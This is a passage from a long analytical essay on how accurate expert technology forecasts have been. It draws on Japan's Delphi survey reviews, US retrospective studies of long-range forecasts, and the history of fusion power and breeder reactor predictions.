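This looks more like a $p$ of about 0.7 than a $p$ of 1 with late arrival dates, where $p$ is the chance that a technology ever arrives in the formula from the first section. It isn't proof, because the leftover topics are presumably the hardest and might still arrive over the next century. According to Yokoo, some of these topics cannot be realized within several decades, and others have become obsolete or lost their point. For someone planning for the next forty years, it makes little difference whether a technology will take a century or never arrive.

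The institute's later *Survey on the Status of Realization of Future Science and Technology* (2023) found almost the same rate. About 70% of its 1,596 topics, most of them from the 1997 and 2001 surveys, had come true at least in part. The list also included 147 topics from 1992 that the 2009 panels had judged unrealized. These would be the best test of whether old failures eventually come true, but they make up only 9% of the list, so the overall rate is almost no guide to how many of them did.

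Assessors usually wait about twenty years before they judge a survey. Twenty years have only just passed since the 2005 survey, and it is still too early to judge those of 2015 and 2019. NISTEP's *Request for Cooperation in the 12th Science and Technology Foresight* (2024) lists about 836 topics for the twelfth survey, extending to 2055.

### Fields and reasons for failure

Counting partial successes, topics in health, life science, the environment and safety came true most often. Information and communications had a high share of full successes. Energy and transport did badly. NISTEP's *Contribution of Science and Technology to Future Society* (2010) attributes this to the amount of systematic planning they require, because people have to revise larger plans more often. Medical researchers, by contrast, tend to keep the same goals for decades.

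The panels also recorded why each unrealized topic had failed. Technical difficulty was the most common reason overall, and in medicine and health it accounted for more than three quarters of the failures. Cost mattered about as much as technical difficulty in energy, transport, construction, space and the oceans. Some topics failed for social reasons. In 1992 the experts expected that by 2009 there would be a practical way to dispose of solidified high-level nuclear waste. There wasn't, and the panel blamed a social problem.

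Yokoo's Japanese original, *Have the Technologies in Past Foresight Surveys Been Realized?* (2010), attributes about 30% of the unrealized communications topics in the 1987 and 1992 surveys to a rival technology doing the job instead. One was an international network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, which experts expected to cover almost every country by 2004. The internet connected those countries instead. Another topic, from the 1992 road-traffic panel or a neighbouring one, was car navigation with optical-fibre gyroscopes, but drivers got satellite navigation. If forecasts were scored on the job done rather than the device used, both would count as successes in predicting direction.

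### Technologies that came early

The assessors did not compare predicted dates with actual ones, because it is often hard to say what year something was realized. The 70% therefore measures whether things happened, not whether the experts got the timing right.

Some technologies arrived earlier than the experts forecast. When assessors reviewed a survey after about twenty years, they found that 20% to 30% of the topics forecast for later dates had already come true, at least in part. The share was higher in life science. The 1992 survey had 46 life-science topics forecast for after 2009, and the panels judged that 29 of them had at least partly arrived by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics came early.

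Yokoo lists thirteen topics from 1992 that arrived more than five years before their forecast dates, including a direct link between brain and computer, gene therapy for many inherited diseases, and space tourism. The panels rated all thirteen as only partly realized, so work on them had begun to succeed earlier than expected, but the full forecasts had not come true.

The cloning forecasts show that a median date can mean little even when it looks accurate. In 1971 the experts expected a technique for cloning laboratory animals from body cells by 2000, and in February 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from such a cell. Yet just before that announcement, experts in the sixth survey had forecast practical livestock cloning for 2015. Practical use is a harder test than a single sheep, which explains some of the gap. Even so, Yokoo argues that the 2000 date should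 be read only as a sign that about half the experts thought cloning might be possible in the long run.

The example also shows a weakness of summarizing experts' answers by their median. A few respondents may have known that a breakthrough was close, but their answers would have barely changed the median.

### Three long waits

Cancer becomes much harder to cure once it spreads to other organs, a process called metastasis. In 1977 Japanese experts expected practical techniques for preventing this by 1993. Two separate groups surveyed in 1982 gave dates of 1999 and 2003. In 1987 the dates were 2002 and 2005, and in 1992 they were 2007 and 2011. In the ninth survey, in 2010, experts expected the technique by 2023 and general use in clinics by 2032. The expected date for use in patients had slipped by 39 years in the 33 years since 1977.

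The 2023 date has passed too. In 2018 American regulators approved apalutamide, a drug that delays the spread of one form of prostate cancer by about two years, and treatment after surgery lowers the risk of metastasis in several other cancers. Doctors still have no general way to prevent metastasis. The topic could fairly be judged partly realized for some cancers, but not yet realized in the sense the experts probably meant.

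Forecasts about solar cells did better, though much depended on how the topics were worded. In 1971 the experts expected materials that turn more than 20% of sunlight into electricity by 1984, and the assessors counted this as realized. In 1982 they expected practical cells made of amorphous silicon, a cheap form of silicon without a regular crystal structure, with an efficiency above 8% by 1990. That also came true. The 1987 survey combined the two ideas and forecast large amorphous cells with an efficiency above 20% by 1998. The 1992 survey moved the date to 2004, and the 2009 panel judged the forecast unrealized.

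Amorphous silicon never came close to 20% efficiency in commercial panels. Manufacturers instead made ordinary crystalline silicon better and cheaper, and panels above 20% are now standard. In 1977, experts had expected cells to exceed 20% efficiency by 1995, at no more than a thousandth of the 1977 price, without naming a material. Panel prices have since fallen by close to that factor, so the forecast was about right on direction but some thirty years early. Experts correctly agreed that cheap, efficient solar power was coming, but those who also agreed on amorphous silicon were wrong about the material. The ninth survey dropped the reference to amorphous silicon and asked about thin-film cells of any material.

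The third case covers two software topics that the 2009 panels marked as failures. In 1977, experts expected programming by voice, which was meant to make computers easier to use, to be practical by 1996. The panel judged that it had not arrived because few people needed it. In 1992, experts expected that by 2009 better ways of verifying programs would let engineers develop large software quickly and without errors. The panel attributed that failure to technical difficulty.

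AI has since changed both verdicts. People can now describe a program aloud in ordinary language and have an AI system write it, so programming by voice works, although the experts of 1977 are unlikely to have had this method in mind. The low demand in 2009 was a poor guide to demand once computers could do most of the programming.

Verification seems "partly realized" for now. Specialists used to take years to prove mathematically that a program behaves as specified. AI systems can now write some of these proofs, and a computer can check them. But a proof covers only the properties someone has specified, and large programs still contain bugs.

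So the unrealized 30% can still change, and a general advance such as AI can revive topics in several fields at once. But these two topics were chosen because their status changed, so they can't show how many of the other unrealized topics have also been revived.

### How far to trust the 70%

Loose scoring is the most serious problem. The panels defined "partly realized" to include topics that had come true on one reading but not on another. One of the thirteen early topics was that cleaner energy and less waste heat would help balance the Earth's heat budget by 2016. The panel rated this partly realized at the end of 2009, when greenhouse gases were still building up in the atmosphere. Another panel gave the same rating to the topic of explaining how people age and using that knowledge in anti-ageing therapy.

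The panels also had little time. According to NISTEP's *The 9th Delphi Survey* (2010), the people who rated the old topics were also preparing the new survey. The twelve panels had 4,320 topics to judge, about 360 each, and were scheduled to do this at one meeting in January 2010, where they would also review the new survey's interim results. Members may have prepared their ratings beforehand, but they can't have investigated each topic in depth.

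The assessors of the 1,596 topics worked more carefully. They first looked for press releases and news reports as evidence that a topic had come true, then put the doubtful cases to a network of experts, and finally to specialists in each field. They reached the same 70%, so haste is less likely to explain the first result. But they kept a generous middle category, which included vaguely defined topics that had come true to some degree.

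Another objection is that the panels chose the topics because they believed in them. The guidelines for the ninth survey called for developments that the panels thought feasible by 2040, with exceptions where necessary. For the 2019 survey, NISTEP described all 702 topics as technologies that people expected to see realized by 2050. This selection makes the record look too good as evidence about technologies in general, but it matters less for whether expert agreement is reliable, since that question is about technologies experts believe in.

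The selection of topics limits any comparison with a single ambitious technology. The topics include a national network for emergency medical care, which Japan largely built, and an HIV vaccine, which nobody has developed. An average over both kinds probably overstates how often the ambitious kind arrives. Other choices would lower the average. Yokoo notes that panels sometimes listed incompatible technologies, which could not all succeed, and sometimes deliberately included challenging topics.

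The panels' choices also follow current concerns. Koiwai (2026), in *Coexistence by Blending and Crossing Boundaries*, compares the topics experts considered most important in the twelfth survey with the results of a 2021 follow-up to the eleventh. Only one of the latest top five, protection of control systems and connected devices against intrusion, had been in the top ten in 2021. Experts' rating of a portable sensor for infections had risen sharply between 2019 and 2021, after the COVID-19 pandemic began. A high importance rating can therefore reflect recent events as much as a technology's prospects.

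Finally, the surveys were meant to influence research policy, and attracting money can help a forecast come true. NISTEP coordinated the eighth survey directly with the officials preparing the government's next science and technology plan. If they funded what the experts expected, the survey was partly responsible for some of the successes. How often this happened is unclear. *Shaping the Future*, a study of Japanese foresight, mentions a critical evaluation which found that policymakers did not know about the exercise, although its results had been better known in earlier decades. Government support also did not guarantee success. Energy has long depended on large state programmes, yet it had one of the lowest realization rates of any field.

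## Studies that scored whether and when separately

The Japanese assessors judged whether forecasts came true, but not whether the dates were right. Few researchers have scored both on the same forecasts, which is necessary to find out if experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when. The clearest claim that they are comes from Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether an event will occur, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend line, are best at predicting when.

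### Forecasts collected for the Pentagon

The article came out of work that the Tauri Group, an American consultancy, did for the US Department of Defense. A first project checked 310 forecasts, and Carie Mullins, one of the article's four authors, reported on a larger one in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents from universities, industry, government and other public sources. Of these forecasts, 2,092 were specific enough to check. The analysts then looked for evidence of whether and when each event had happened, and reached an answer for 1,055 forecasts, about half of the 2,092.

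Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only two made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasts about computers and robots also did better than the rest, much as Albright found for Kahn and Wiener's list, but nothing in the data explained why. The conclusion about "if" and "when" rests on the finding that expert methods produced the most forecasts whose events had happened.

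This is weaker support than it sounds. An event can't happen close to its predicted date without happening, so every method scores at least as well on "whether" as on "when". Only the comparison between methods is informative, and the methods were not applied to the same questions. Forecasters tend to extend a trend line when they have a series of numbers and to ask a panel when they don't. If the panels happened to be asked about technologies that engineers were already building, more of the events they predicted would have happened for that reason alone.

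### The long-range follow-up

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, later commissioned Mullins to repeat the exercise with forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) took 769 forecasts from 16 documents, on subjects that included population and the economy as well as technology, and established the outcome of 435. A forecast counted as a success if the event missed the predicted date by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. A 1964 forecast for 2000, for example, succeeded if the event happened between about 1989 and 2011.

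Mullins dropped twelve forecasts whose dates were wrong by more than 23 years. The table shows the results for the rest, except those from two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts | Event happened | Happened near the predicted date | Average error when it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panels | 58 | 19 (33%) | 10 (17%) | 10.1 years |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 64 (50%) | 40 (31%) | 6.7 years |
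| Models | 107 | 63 (59%) | 41 (38%) | 5.0 years |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 25 (69%) | 15 (42%) | 7.3 years |
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 52 (67%) | 38 (49%) | 5.4 years |

This reverses the 2013 result on whether forecast events happen. The events that expert panels forecast happened least often, at about half the rate of those forecast from quantitative trends. Expert panels were also the worst at predicting dates. Adding back the dropped forecasts, all of which were about events that did happen, raises the experts' rate only to 36%.

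All but one of the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's RAND study, so the table compares one exercise from 1964 with a variety of later work. The quantitative forecasts came from NASA and United Nations agencies, and half of them were about urban and rural populations. A growing city will eventually pass most population figures a demographer might forecast, but no such trend was leading towards weather control. Because the experts had harder questions, the comparison cannot show that trend lines would have done better on the same ones.

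Mullins gave the RAND study a lower score than the 68% that Gordon's review implied. Mullins, who also covered other panels' forecasts, found that about a third of the events had happened and about a sixth had happened near the predicted date. Anyone who quotes a success rate for the RAND study needs to say which items it covers and what counted as success.

Experts succeeded 17% of the time, while Mullins put the success rate of a random guess at 21%. Mullins also reports that every method beat an uninformed guess, which these figures don't support for experts. Expert panels passed the statistical test, but it checked only whether a method was clearly *worse* than guessing, so passing doesn't show that they were better.

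The 21% benchmark may itself be too demanding. To calculate it, Mullins assumed that each event would happen at some point in a 59-year period and was equally likely to happen in any year. In the notation of the first section, this sets $p$, the chance that the technology ever arrives, to 1. If many of the events were never going to happen, random dates would have scored below 21%. The benchmark also tests only timing, so it cannot show whether experts can tell which technologies will arrive.

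### Early as often as late

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, and Mullins found the same for long-range forecasts. A forecast date can be compared with an actual date only if the event has happened, which is why these findings seem to contradict the many over-optimistic dates in the RAND study.

Suppose experts predict that ten technologies will arrive in 2000. Three arrive in 1995, three arrive in 2005, and four still haven't arrived. The average error for the six that arrived is zero, because the early and late arrivals cancel out. But only three of the ten had arrived by 2000, and the average excludes the four worst forecasts.

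Something similar happened with the expert forecasts in Mullins's data. Of the events forecast, 39 had not happened, and the 19 that did happen came about six years earlier than predicted, on average. Looking only at those 19 would suggest that the experts were too cautious.

Some of the early arrivals were also doubtful. In the RAND study, the panel predicted that soldiers would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. Mullins's team matched this to the bazooka, which dates from 1942, and recorded the forecast as 42 years off. The panel presumably had something more advanced in mind. Mullins dropped this forecast as an outlier, but noted that several others from the same study described things that seemed to exist already.

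Among technologies that arrived, experts' dates were not consistently too early. This finding applies only to technologies that arrive, and nobody knows whether a technology that has not yet arrived will do so.

### Eighty per cent right, with a bias

A more direct test comes from cognitive rehabilitation therapy, a small medical field that helps people with brain injuries recover skills such as memory and attention. In 1987 Frederick Parente asked fifty licensed professionals to predict whether and when each of 31 possible developments in the field would occur. In *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*, Finley and Parente (2019) used national health statistics to check which developments had occurred. They asked another twelve professionals, most of whom had been practising at the time of the original survey, to date the remaining ones.

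The 1987 group was right about whether a development would happen in about 80% of cases. Its dates were accurate to within one to five years. But it had a significant bias towards false positives, meaning it expected developments that did not happen.

People can be right 80% of the time and still be biased if most of the developments in question happen. Apart from the total of 31, the numbers in the next table are invented to fit the reported accuracy and the direction of the bias.

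| | Happened | Did not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts expected it | 22 | 5 | 27 |
| Experts did not expect it | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 23 | 8 | 31 |

These experts are right in 25 of 31 cases (81%), but they foresee only three of the eight failures. Someone who answered "yes" every time would be right in 23 cases (74%).

In the invented table, the experts say "yes" to about 96% of the developments that happen (22 of 23) and about 63% of those that don't (5 of 8). Dividing the first figure by the second shows that a "yes" multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5, which in this field raises the chance from 74% to 81%. In a field where only 30% of proposed technologies arrive, a "yes" from equally discerning experts would raise the chance to about 40%. The real survey may have contained more or fewer correct "no" answers than the invented table, but either way the 80% partly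 reflects how often developments in this field happen, so it can't simply be applied to fusion power.

There are other reasons for caution. Parente helped score a survey he had run himself, and the twelve professionals who supplied dates probably relied on memory. Clinicians can also bring about some changes in their own field by working differently, which the RAND panel could not do for the weather.

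The same bias appears among people who forecast as a hobby. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, analysed 47,548 predictions on the website PredictionBook, where users give a probability for each event. Events happened less often than the users expected, and the gap was wider for predictions more than a year ahead. A rough correction fitted to the data lowers a stated 70% to about 49% for events more than five years away. The combined forecasts on Metaculus, a more formal website, were accurate on average for the coming year but too high for events further away.

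Rethink Priorities suggests that people neglect base rates, because most questions are about whether a specific thing will happen and forecasters are reluctant to give a low probability to something that sounds plausible. Most of these forecasters were not experts in the subjects, and only about 3% of the PredictionBook predictions looked more than five years ahead. But a technology that specialists can describe in detail sounds plausible almost by definition, so the explanation could well apply to specialists too.

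### Does knowing the field help?

Wise found that knowing the particular subject did not make predictions more accurate, which is a reason to doubt that experts have any special insight into whether a technology will arrive. This doesn't strictly contradict Fye and colleagues, because they compared forecasting methods, while Wise compared experts with other people. Expert panels could do better than trend lines at predicting whether a technology will arrive, and a panel of well-informed amateurs could do just as well as the experts.

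Wise also found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. So even if experts are too hopeful, someone who always bets on the status quo would not necessarily do better. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about technical changes, so agreement that a device will work is better evidence than agreement about its effects on society.

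A large study of political forecasts gives Wise some support. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to estimate the probabilities of political events in countries inside and outside their specialities. On questions that mostly looked three to five years ahead, the experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average, while non-experts' probabilities differed by about 14. Politics may be harder to predict than engineering, where a specialist at least knows which laws of nature apply.

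Kreling's review of a 1969 Delphi survey is evidence against the experts on when technologies would arrive, but it offers little evidence on whether they would. The survey's own contributors judged their forecasts over-optimistic. Kreling published the review in 1977, at most eight years after the survey, which was long enough to show that dates had slipped but too soon to show that many of the technologies would never arrive.

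### Why these studies teach less than they seem to

Luke Muehlhauser, who had earlier assessed the scoring of Kahn and Wiener's list, looked for systematic evaluations of forecasts at least ten years ahead and found, among others, the article by Fye and colleagues and an evaluation by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011). He also commissioned the 2018 study from Mullins. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concludes that it is difficult to learn much of value from such exercises, and gives seven reasons, which don't affect every study equally.

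Vague wording makes forecasts hard to score. The RAND study predicted a central data store with "wide access", which could mean access for thousands of people or for billions, and the arrival date differs by decades depending on the reading. Mullins's analysts needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation for 41% of the forecasts they settled. The Pentagon studies left out the vaguest forecasts, which made the scoring more reliable but limited the results to forecasters who made specific predictions. Wise's category of predictions "in the process of fulfilment" has the same weakness as Japan's "partly realized".

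Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. Mullins could not settle 43% of the usable forecasts in the 2018 study, for lack of time or information, and the 2012 project left about half unsettled. Failures may well be harder to confirm than successes, because a new product gets press coverage and the absence of one usually doesn't. If so, the published figures for the share of forecast events that happened are too high.

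Muehlhauser's third reason is that forecasters seldom say how confident they are. In the Pentagon studies and the 2018 follow-up, analysts counted statements using "will", "should", "likely" or "probably" as predictions that the event would occur, and discarded statements that it "may" or "could" happen. An expert who thought a technology 65% likely therefore received the same score as one who was certain of it. Because the scores leave out experts' doubt about $p$, they are seriously limited as evidence of whether agreement on direction is reliable.

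Nearly all the studies, like Kahn and Wiener's list, lack a baseline to show how easy the forecasts were. Muehlhauser does not find the random guesses used as baselines in Fye and colleagues or in Mullins convincing. For the rehabilitation survey, the natural baseline would be a person who answers "yes" to everything, as in the invented table. Wise does better because he compares experts with non-experts, which provides a rough baseline.

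Muehlhauser also points out that most forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since the organisers seem to have had no definite plan to check the results. This applies to the RAND panels and probably to many of the forecasts in the Pentagon studies. Tetlock's experts, by contrast, knew they would be scored, although their names would stay secret.

His sixth reason is that nobody assigned forecasting methods to questions at random, so a difference between methods may come from the subjects, the period or the people. This is the main objection to the "if" and "when" conclusion of Fye and colleagues, and to its reversal in 2018.

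The seventh is relevance. Muehlhauser asked whether past exercises resembled his own organisation's forecasts about grants. Similarly, we may not learn much about a single ambitious technology from forecasts of changes in a branch of therapy or of the growth of cities.

Muehlhauser found further faults in the 2018 study after it was finished. Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, even if it only described what would be true in a given year. In 1975, for instance, NASA predicted which antennas its deep-space stations would have in 1985. The analysts marked this wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, though he thinks others could rescore its forecasts using different methods.

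One forecast in that collection, "In the year 2000, fusion power will not be a significant source of energy", was correct. Mullins's appendix states that the data contain no negative forecasts, so the analysts evidently did not count this one as negative. Negative forecasts are needed to test judgement about "whether". Positive forecasts alone can show how often the experts' expectations came true, but not how often the experts would have recognised a technology that was going to fail. The rehabilitation survey could test this because its fifty professionals could answer that a development would not happen, and they did badly on that judgement.

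## Fusion power and the breeder reactor

Fusion power and the breeder reactor are useful cases because many physicists of the 1950s expected both, governments paid for both, and planners wrote down dates for their arrival. They can show how expectations for one large technology change over the decades and why it fails to appear, which averages over hundreds of forecasts can't. Today's nuclear power stations use fission, which splits heavy atoms such as uranium. Fusion joins light atoms, as the Sun does. A breeder is a fission reactor that makes more fuel than it uses.

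### Seventy years of dates for fusion

In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic energy programme, opened a United Nations conference in Geneva by predicting that people would be able to get energy from controlled fusion within 20 years. Scientific American called the prediction one of the meeting's major surprises. At the next conference, in 1958, a journalist asked him how long it would take now. "Twenty minus two", he replied, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. Amasa Bishop, who directed the American programme, thought it reasonable to hope for a full-scale device "within the next decade or two", as quoted in ITER's *When fusion was almost there*.

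People remember these predictions because they were bold, but most of Bhabha's colleagues were more careful. Time magazine reported from the 1958 conference that nearly all the scientists there thought practical fusion power was many years off. Physicists at a meeting in New York heard a progress report on fusion, and Time gave their consensus as "decades, perhaps generations away". The scientists agreed that fusion power was coming but were so vague about when that hardly anything could have contradicted them.

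Other forecasters were more definite. The RAND panel's median forecast was 1986. In February 1968 David Rose, an American fusion researcher, told *Science News* that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the power grid 20 to 30 years after that. If development had begun in 1973, fusion would have reached the grid between 1993 and 2003 on his timeline. When the magazine revisited his forecast fifty years later, Temming reported in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* that optimists expected the first power plants no sooner than 2040. The hoped-for date had moved back by about forty years.

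### Is fusion getting closer?

An old joke holds that fusion is 30 years away and always will be. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) set out to test it in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* They searched the literature and found 45 sources from 1986 to 2022 with remarks about when fusion would be ready. They separated remarks about a first demonstration plant from those about a first commercial plant, then fitted lines and curves to the number of years each remark gave. They conclude that the joke is "proven wrong, technically speaking", and that progress is accelerating.

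The first two columns of the table give their headline figures. The third adds the years away to the year of the estimate.

| Year of the estimate | Years away | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

The implied date for fusion power became almost thirty years later over two decades, then stayed the same from 2012 to 2022. The expected wait therefore fell by the full ten years in that last decade, which had not happened before.

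The figures are also less solid than they look, because they are points on a curve that Takeda and colleagues fitted to the remarks about demonstration plants, not averages of what scientists wrote in those years. Only one of those remarks dates from before 2000. It comes from 1989, and its wording, that fusion "was 10 or 20 years away", suggests its author was recalling an old promise. The figure of 19.3 years for 1992 therefore depends on one remark and the shape of the curve. The sources that date from 1991 and 1992 put commercial fusion 30 years and 40 to 50 years away.

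At least twelve of the 45 sources only repeat the joke that fusion is always decades away. Takeda and colleagues count "Fusion has been 50 years away since I was a boy" as an estimate of 50 years. They do the same with a book whose author wanted to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away. They argue that a writer who repeats a number probably agrees with it, but that seems wrong when the writer is mocking or rebutting it. They also count another book twice, for its 2005 and 2012 editions, which both promise electricity "within 30 years".

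The straight-line trends do not support steady progress. The expected wait falls by 2.5 years per decade for demonstration plants and by 4.3 for commercial plants (the article's text swaps these figures). The p-values, the chance of seeing a trend at least this strong if there were none, are 0.21 and 0.17, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only the curved fits are statistically significant. They show the expected wait lengthening until 2006 for demonstration plants and until 2001 for commercial plants, when the commercial curve peaked at 53 years, and shortening afterwards.

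Without the eleven jokes, the fitted wait for commercial fusion falls by about six years per decade, which is still far from significant (p is about 0.23). Without the 1989 remark, the fitted wait for a demonstration plant falls by 5.7 years per decade (p is about 0.02), so experts' estimates of that wait have probably shortened since 2000. But because the wait is shortening by less than ten years per decade, the predicted date is still moving later.

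The review also omits forecasts from before 1986, including Bhabha's 20 years and Rose's 25 to 35, so it can't test a joke about the whole history of fusion. The 2022 figure of 17.8 years looks much like Bhabha's 1955 forecast.

Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, draws a gloomier rule from sixty years in plasma physics: after 10 years of research the reactor was 10 years away, after 20 years it was 20 years away, and so on. The rule roughly fits a 1976 American plan, which aimed for a reactor in 22 years when the research was about 25 years old, but Rose's forecast was longer than the rule implies and recent ones are much shorter. Turchi doesn't conclude that fusion will never come. Engineers used to tell the same 30-year joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use. Turchi thinks quick, frequent trials helped electric propulsion, whereas a useful fusion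 experiment may be too large and expensive to repeat often.

### What physicists achieved

Dates are only one way to measure progress. Fusion fuel has to reach about 100 million degrees, at which it becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles. It must also stay dense and hot for long enough. The usual yardstick is the gain:

$$Q = \frac{\text{fusion energy released}}{\text{energy put into heating the fuel}}$$

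Breakeven is a $Q$ of 1. Reaching it depends on the plasma's temperature and on the product of its density and the time it holds its heat. The easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Other fuels need a product at least ten times higher.

Between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, physicists raised the product of density, time and temperature roughly ten-thousandfold. The best results came from tokamaks, ring-shaped chambers in which magnetic fields hold the plasma. The Long Now Foundation, an American group that promotes long-term thinking, puts the highest $Q$ reached by the Joint European Torus, a tokamak in England, at 0.67.

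A different method passed breakeven first. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, lasers compress a tiny capsule of fuel. In December 2022 they delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and fusion released 3.15, a $Q$ of about 1.5. The inventor Danny Hillis had bet in 2010 that somebody would do this by the end of 2020, so he was right about the direction but two years too optimistic about the date. "I am often surprised how long it takes to get there", he told the foundation. Ed Moses, NIF's director at the time of the bet, had made a much stronger claim, that a laser engine could produce "clean fusion power this decade", but none did.

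The difference between the two forecasts is the difference between a demonstration and a product. $Q$ ignores the energy that the equipment wastes, and NIF drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid to fire those lasers. A power station needs an *engineering* gain above 1, which counts everything the plant consumes. In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?*, published in May 2026, researchers list what else is missing:

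- **Repetition.** NIF fires one to three times a day, and a laser power station would need about ten shots a second.
- **Materials.** The parts nearest the plasma must survive intense heat and radiation for years.
- **Tritium.** It is scarce, so a plant must breed its own, at rates that nobody has demonstrated.

Takeda, who also co-founded a fusion start-up, argues in the same article that the biggest obstacle now is making all the parts work together, since solving one problem doesn't solve the others.

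### Where fusion stands in late 2026

The largest project is ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France. Its designers want a $Q$ of 10, but it will not generate electricity. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that engineers had installed the sixth of nine sections of its core, almost six months ahead of schedule, and planned to install the last in about a year. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reported that Europe's final section of the vacuum vessel had reached the site by October. However, the schedule is recent. As late as 2018 the managers planned to switch the machine on in 2025, but in 2024 they moved the start of research to 2034 and the first use of tritium to 2039.

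More than fifty private companies hope to be faster. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a compact tokamak in Massachusetts to pass breakeven, and Helion Energy agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. Euronews' *La prima centrale a fusione laser al mondo viene costruita in Germania* (2026) describes a laser-fusion power station in Germany as already under construction. But Tammy Ma, who leads fusion technology work at the laboratory that runs NIF, told Gizmodo in May that no other facility had come close to NIF's energy gain. By then NIF had achieved ignition ten times.

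Forecasts again put fusion power in the near future. In a 2022 Fusion Industry Association survey cited by Takeda and colleagues, three out of four companies expected to generate power during the 2030s. The companies know their machines better than outsiders do, but they also use their forecasts to raise money. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils fusion energy roadmap* (2026) reports that the European Commission published a strategy in December 2026 that aims at commercialisation by 2034 and proposes two pilot facilities, one for magnetic and one for laser fusion. Enthusiasm has spread beyond the industry. When Takeda asked 4,000 members of the Japanese public when fusion would first generate electricity, the most common answer, from 27%, was within ten years.

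### Was fusion short of money?

Many fusion researchers reply that the forecasts assumed funding that never came. Their best evidence is the US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). It gave five programmes, or "Logics", each with its own level of funding, rather than a single date. The costs are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from 1978 to the start of a demonstration reactor.

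| Programme | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| I. Steady research | Perhaps never | No total given |
| II. Moderate growth | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The accelerated programme would have been cheaper overall than the moderate one because it would have taken fewer years, but it needed more money each year, which Congress didn't provide. Oil became cheaper in the 1980s, and the government dropped its goal of a working reactor by 2000. In 1995 Congress gave the programme 40% less than the energy department had requested and told it to concentrate on science, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*. A defender can fairly say that the United States chose something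 like Logic I and got the result ERDA had predicted. Carlos Romero Talamás, the founder of another fusion start-up, says in Gizmodo's article that researchers left during the lean years and many never returned, so later money bought less.

This shows that the forecasters were not simply wrong, but it doesn't show that money would have been enough. ERDA expected the pace to depend on physics and engineering results as well as funding. Even within the aggressive programme, the date for the tokamak reactor ranged from 1995 with good results to 2005 with disappointing ones. If both the physics and the engineering turned out badly, the plan gave no date for a reactor, only a reassessment in 1982.

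Projects that did get their money are a better test, and they also ran late or fell short. The plan's first big machine, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, was due in mid-1981 but began operating in December 1982. At its best, in 1994, it produced about a quarter as much power as went into heating the plasma. NIF had ample funding as a nuclear weapons facility, but its first ignition campaign failed in 2012, and it didn't achieve ignition until 2022. Much of ITER's latest delay came from repairing faulty parts.

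Faster spending could also have gone to the wrong design. In ERAB (1986), the energy department's research advisory board warned that settling early on the conventional tokamak might delay an attractive commercial reactor if a different design proved better. More money would probably have brought fusion closer, but nobody knows whether it would have delivered a reactor by 1998.

ERDA's planners acknowledged that others would decide on the need for fusion and its funding. Whether a technology arrives depends partly on whether somebody keeps paying for it, and plasma physicists have no special knowledge of that. People who took the physicists' confidence as a forecast of fusion power were therefore relying on them for a political judgement as well as a scientific one.

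### How a breeder makes fuel

Governments did spend heavily on the breeder. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which turns into plutonium-239 within days of absorbing a neutron. Plutonium-239 also works as fuel. Ordinary reactors make some plutonium this way, but they burn more fuel than they make.

A breeder reactor uses fast neutrons to make more plutonium than it consumes. When a fast neutron splits a plutonium atom, the atom releases nearly three neutrons on average. One has to split the next atom, and another has to make a new plutonium atom to replace the one just used. If engineers can catch enough of the rest in a surrounding blanket of uranium-238, the reactor gains plutonium. Water would slow the neutrons down, so nearly all designs carry the heat away with liquid sodium, a metal that burns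 in air and reacts violently with water.

Breeder reactors were attractive because, in theory, they can extract up to a hundred times as much energy from a kilogram of uranium as ordinary reactors can. Planners in the early 1970s expected nuclear power to double every decade, and they thought uranium was scarce. If both were true, ordinary reactors would run short of affordable fuel and breeders would have to replace them. The official historian Margaret Gowing recorded that the importance of breeders was "the only point on which there was general agreement" among Britain's nuclear physicists after the war.

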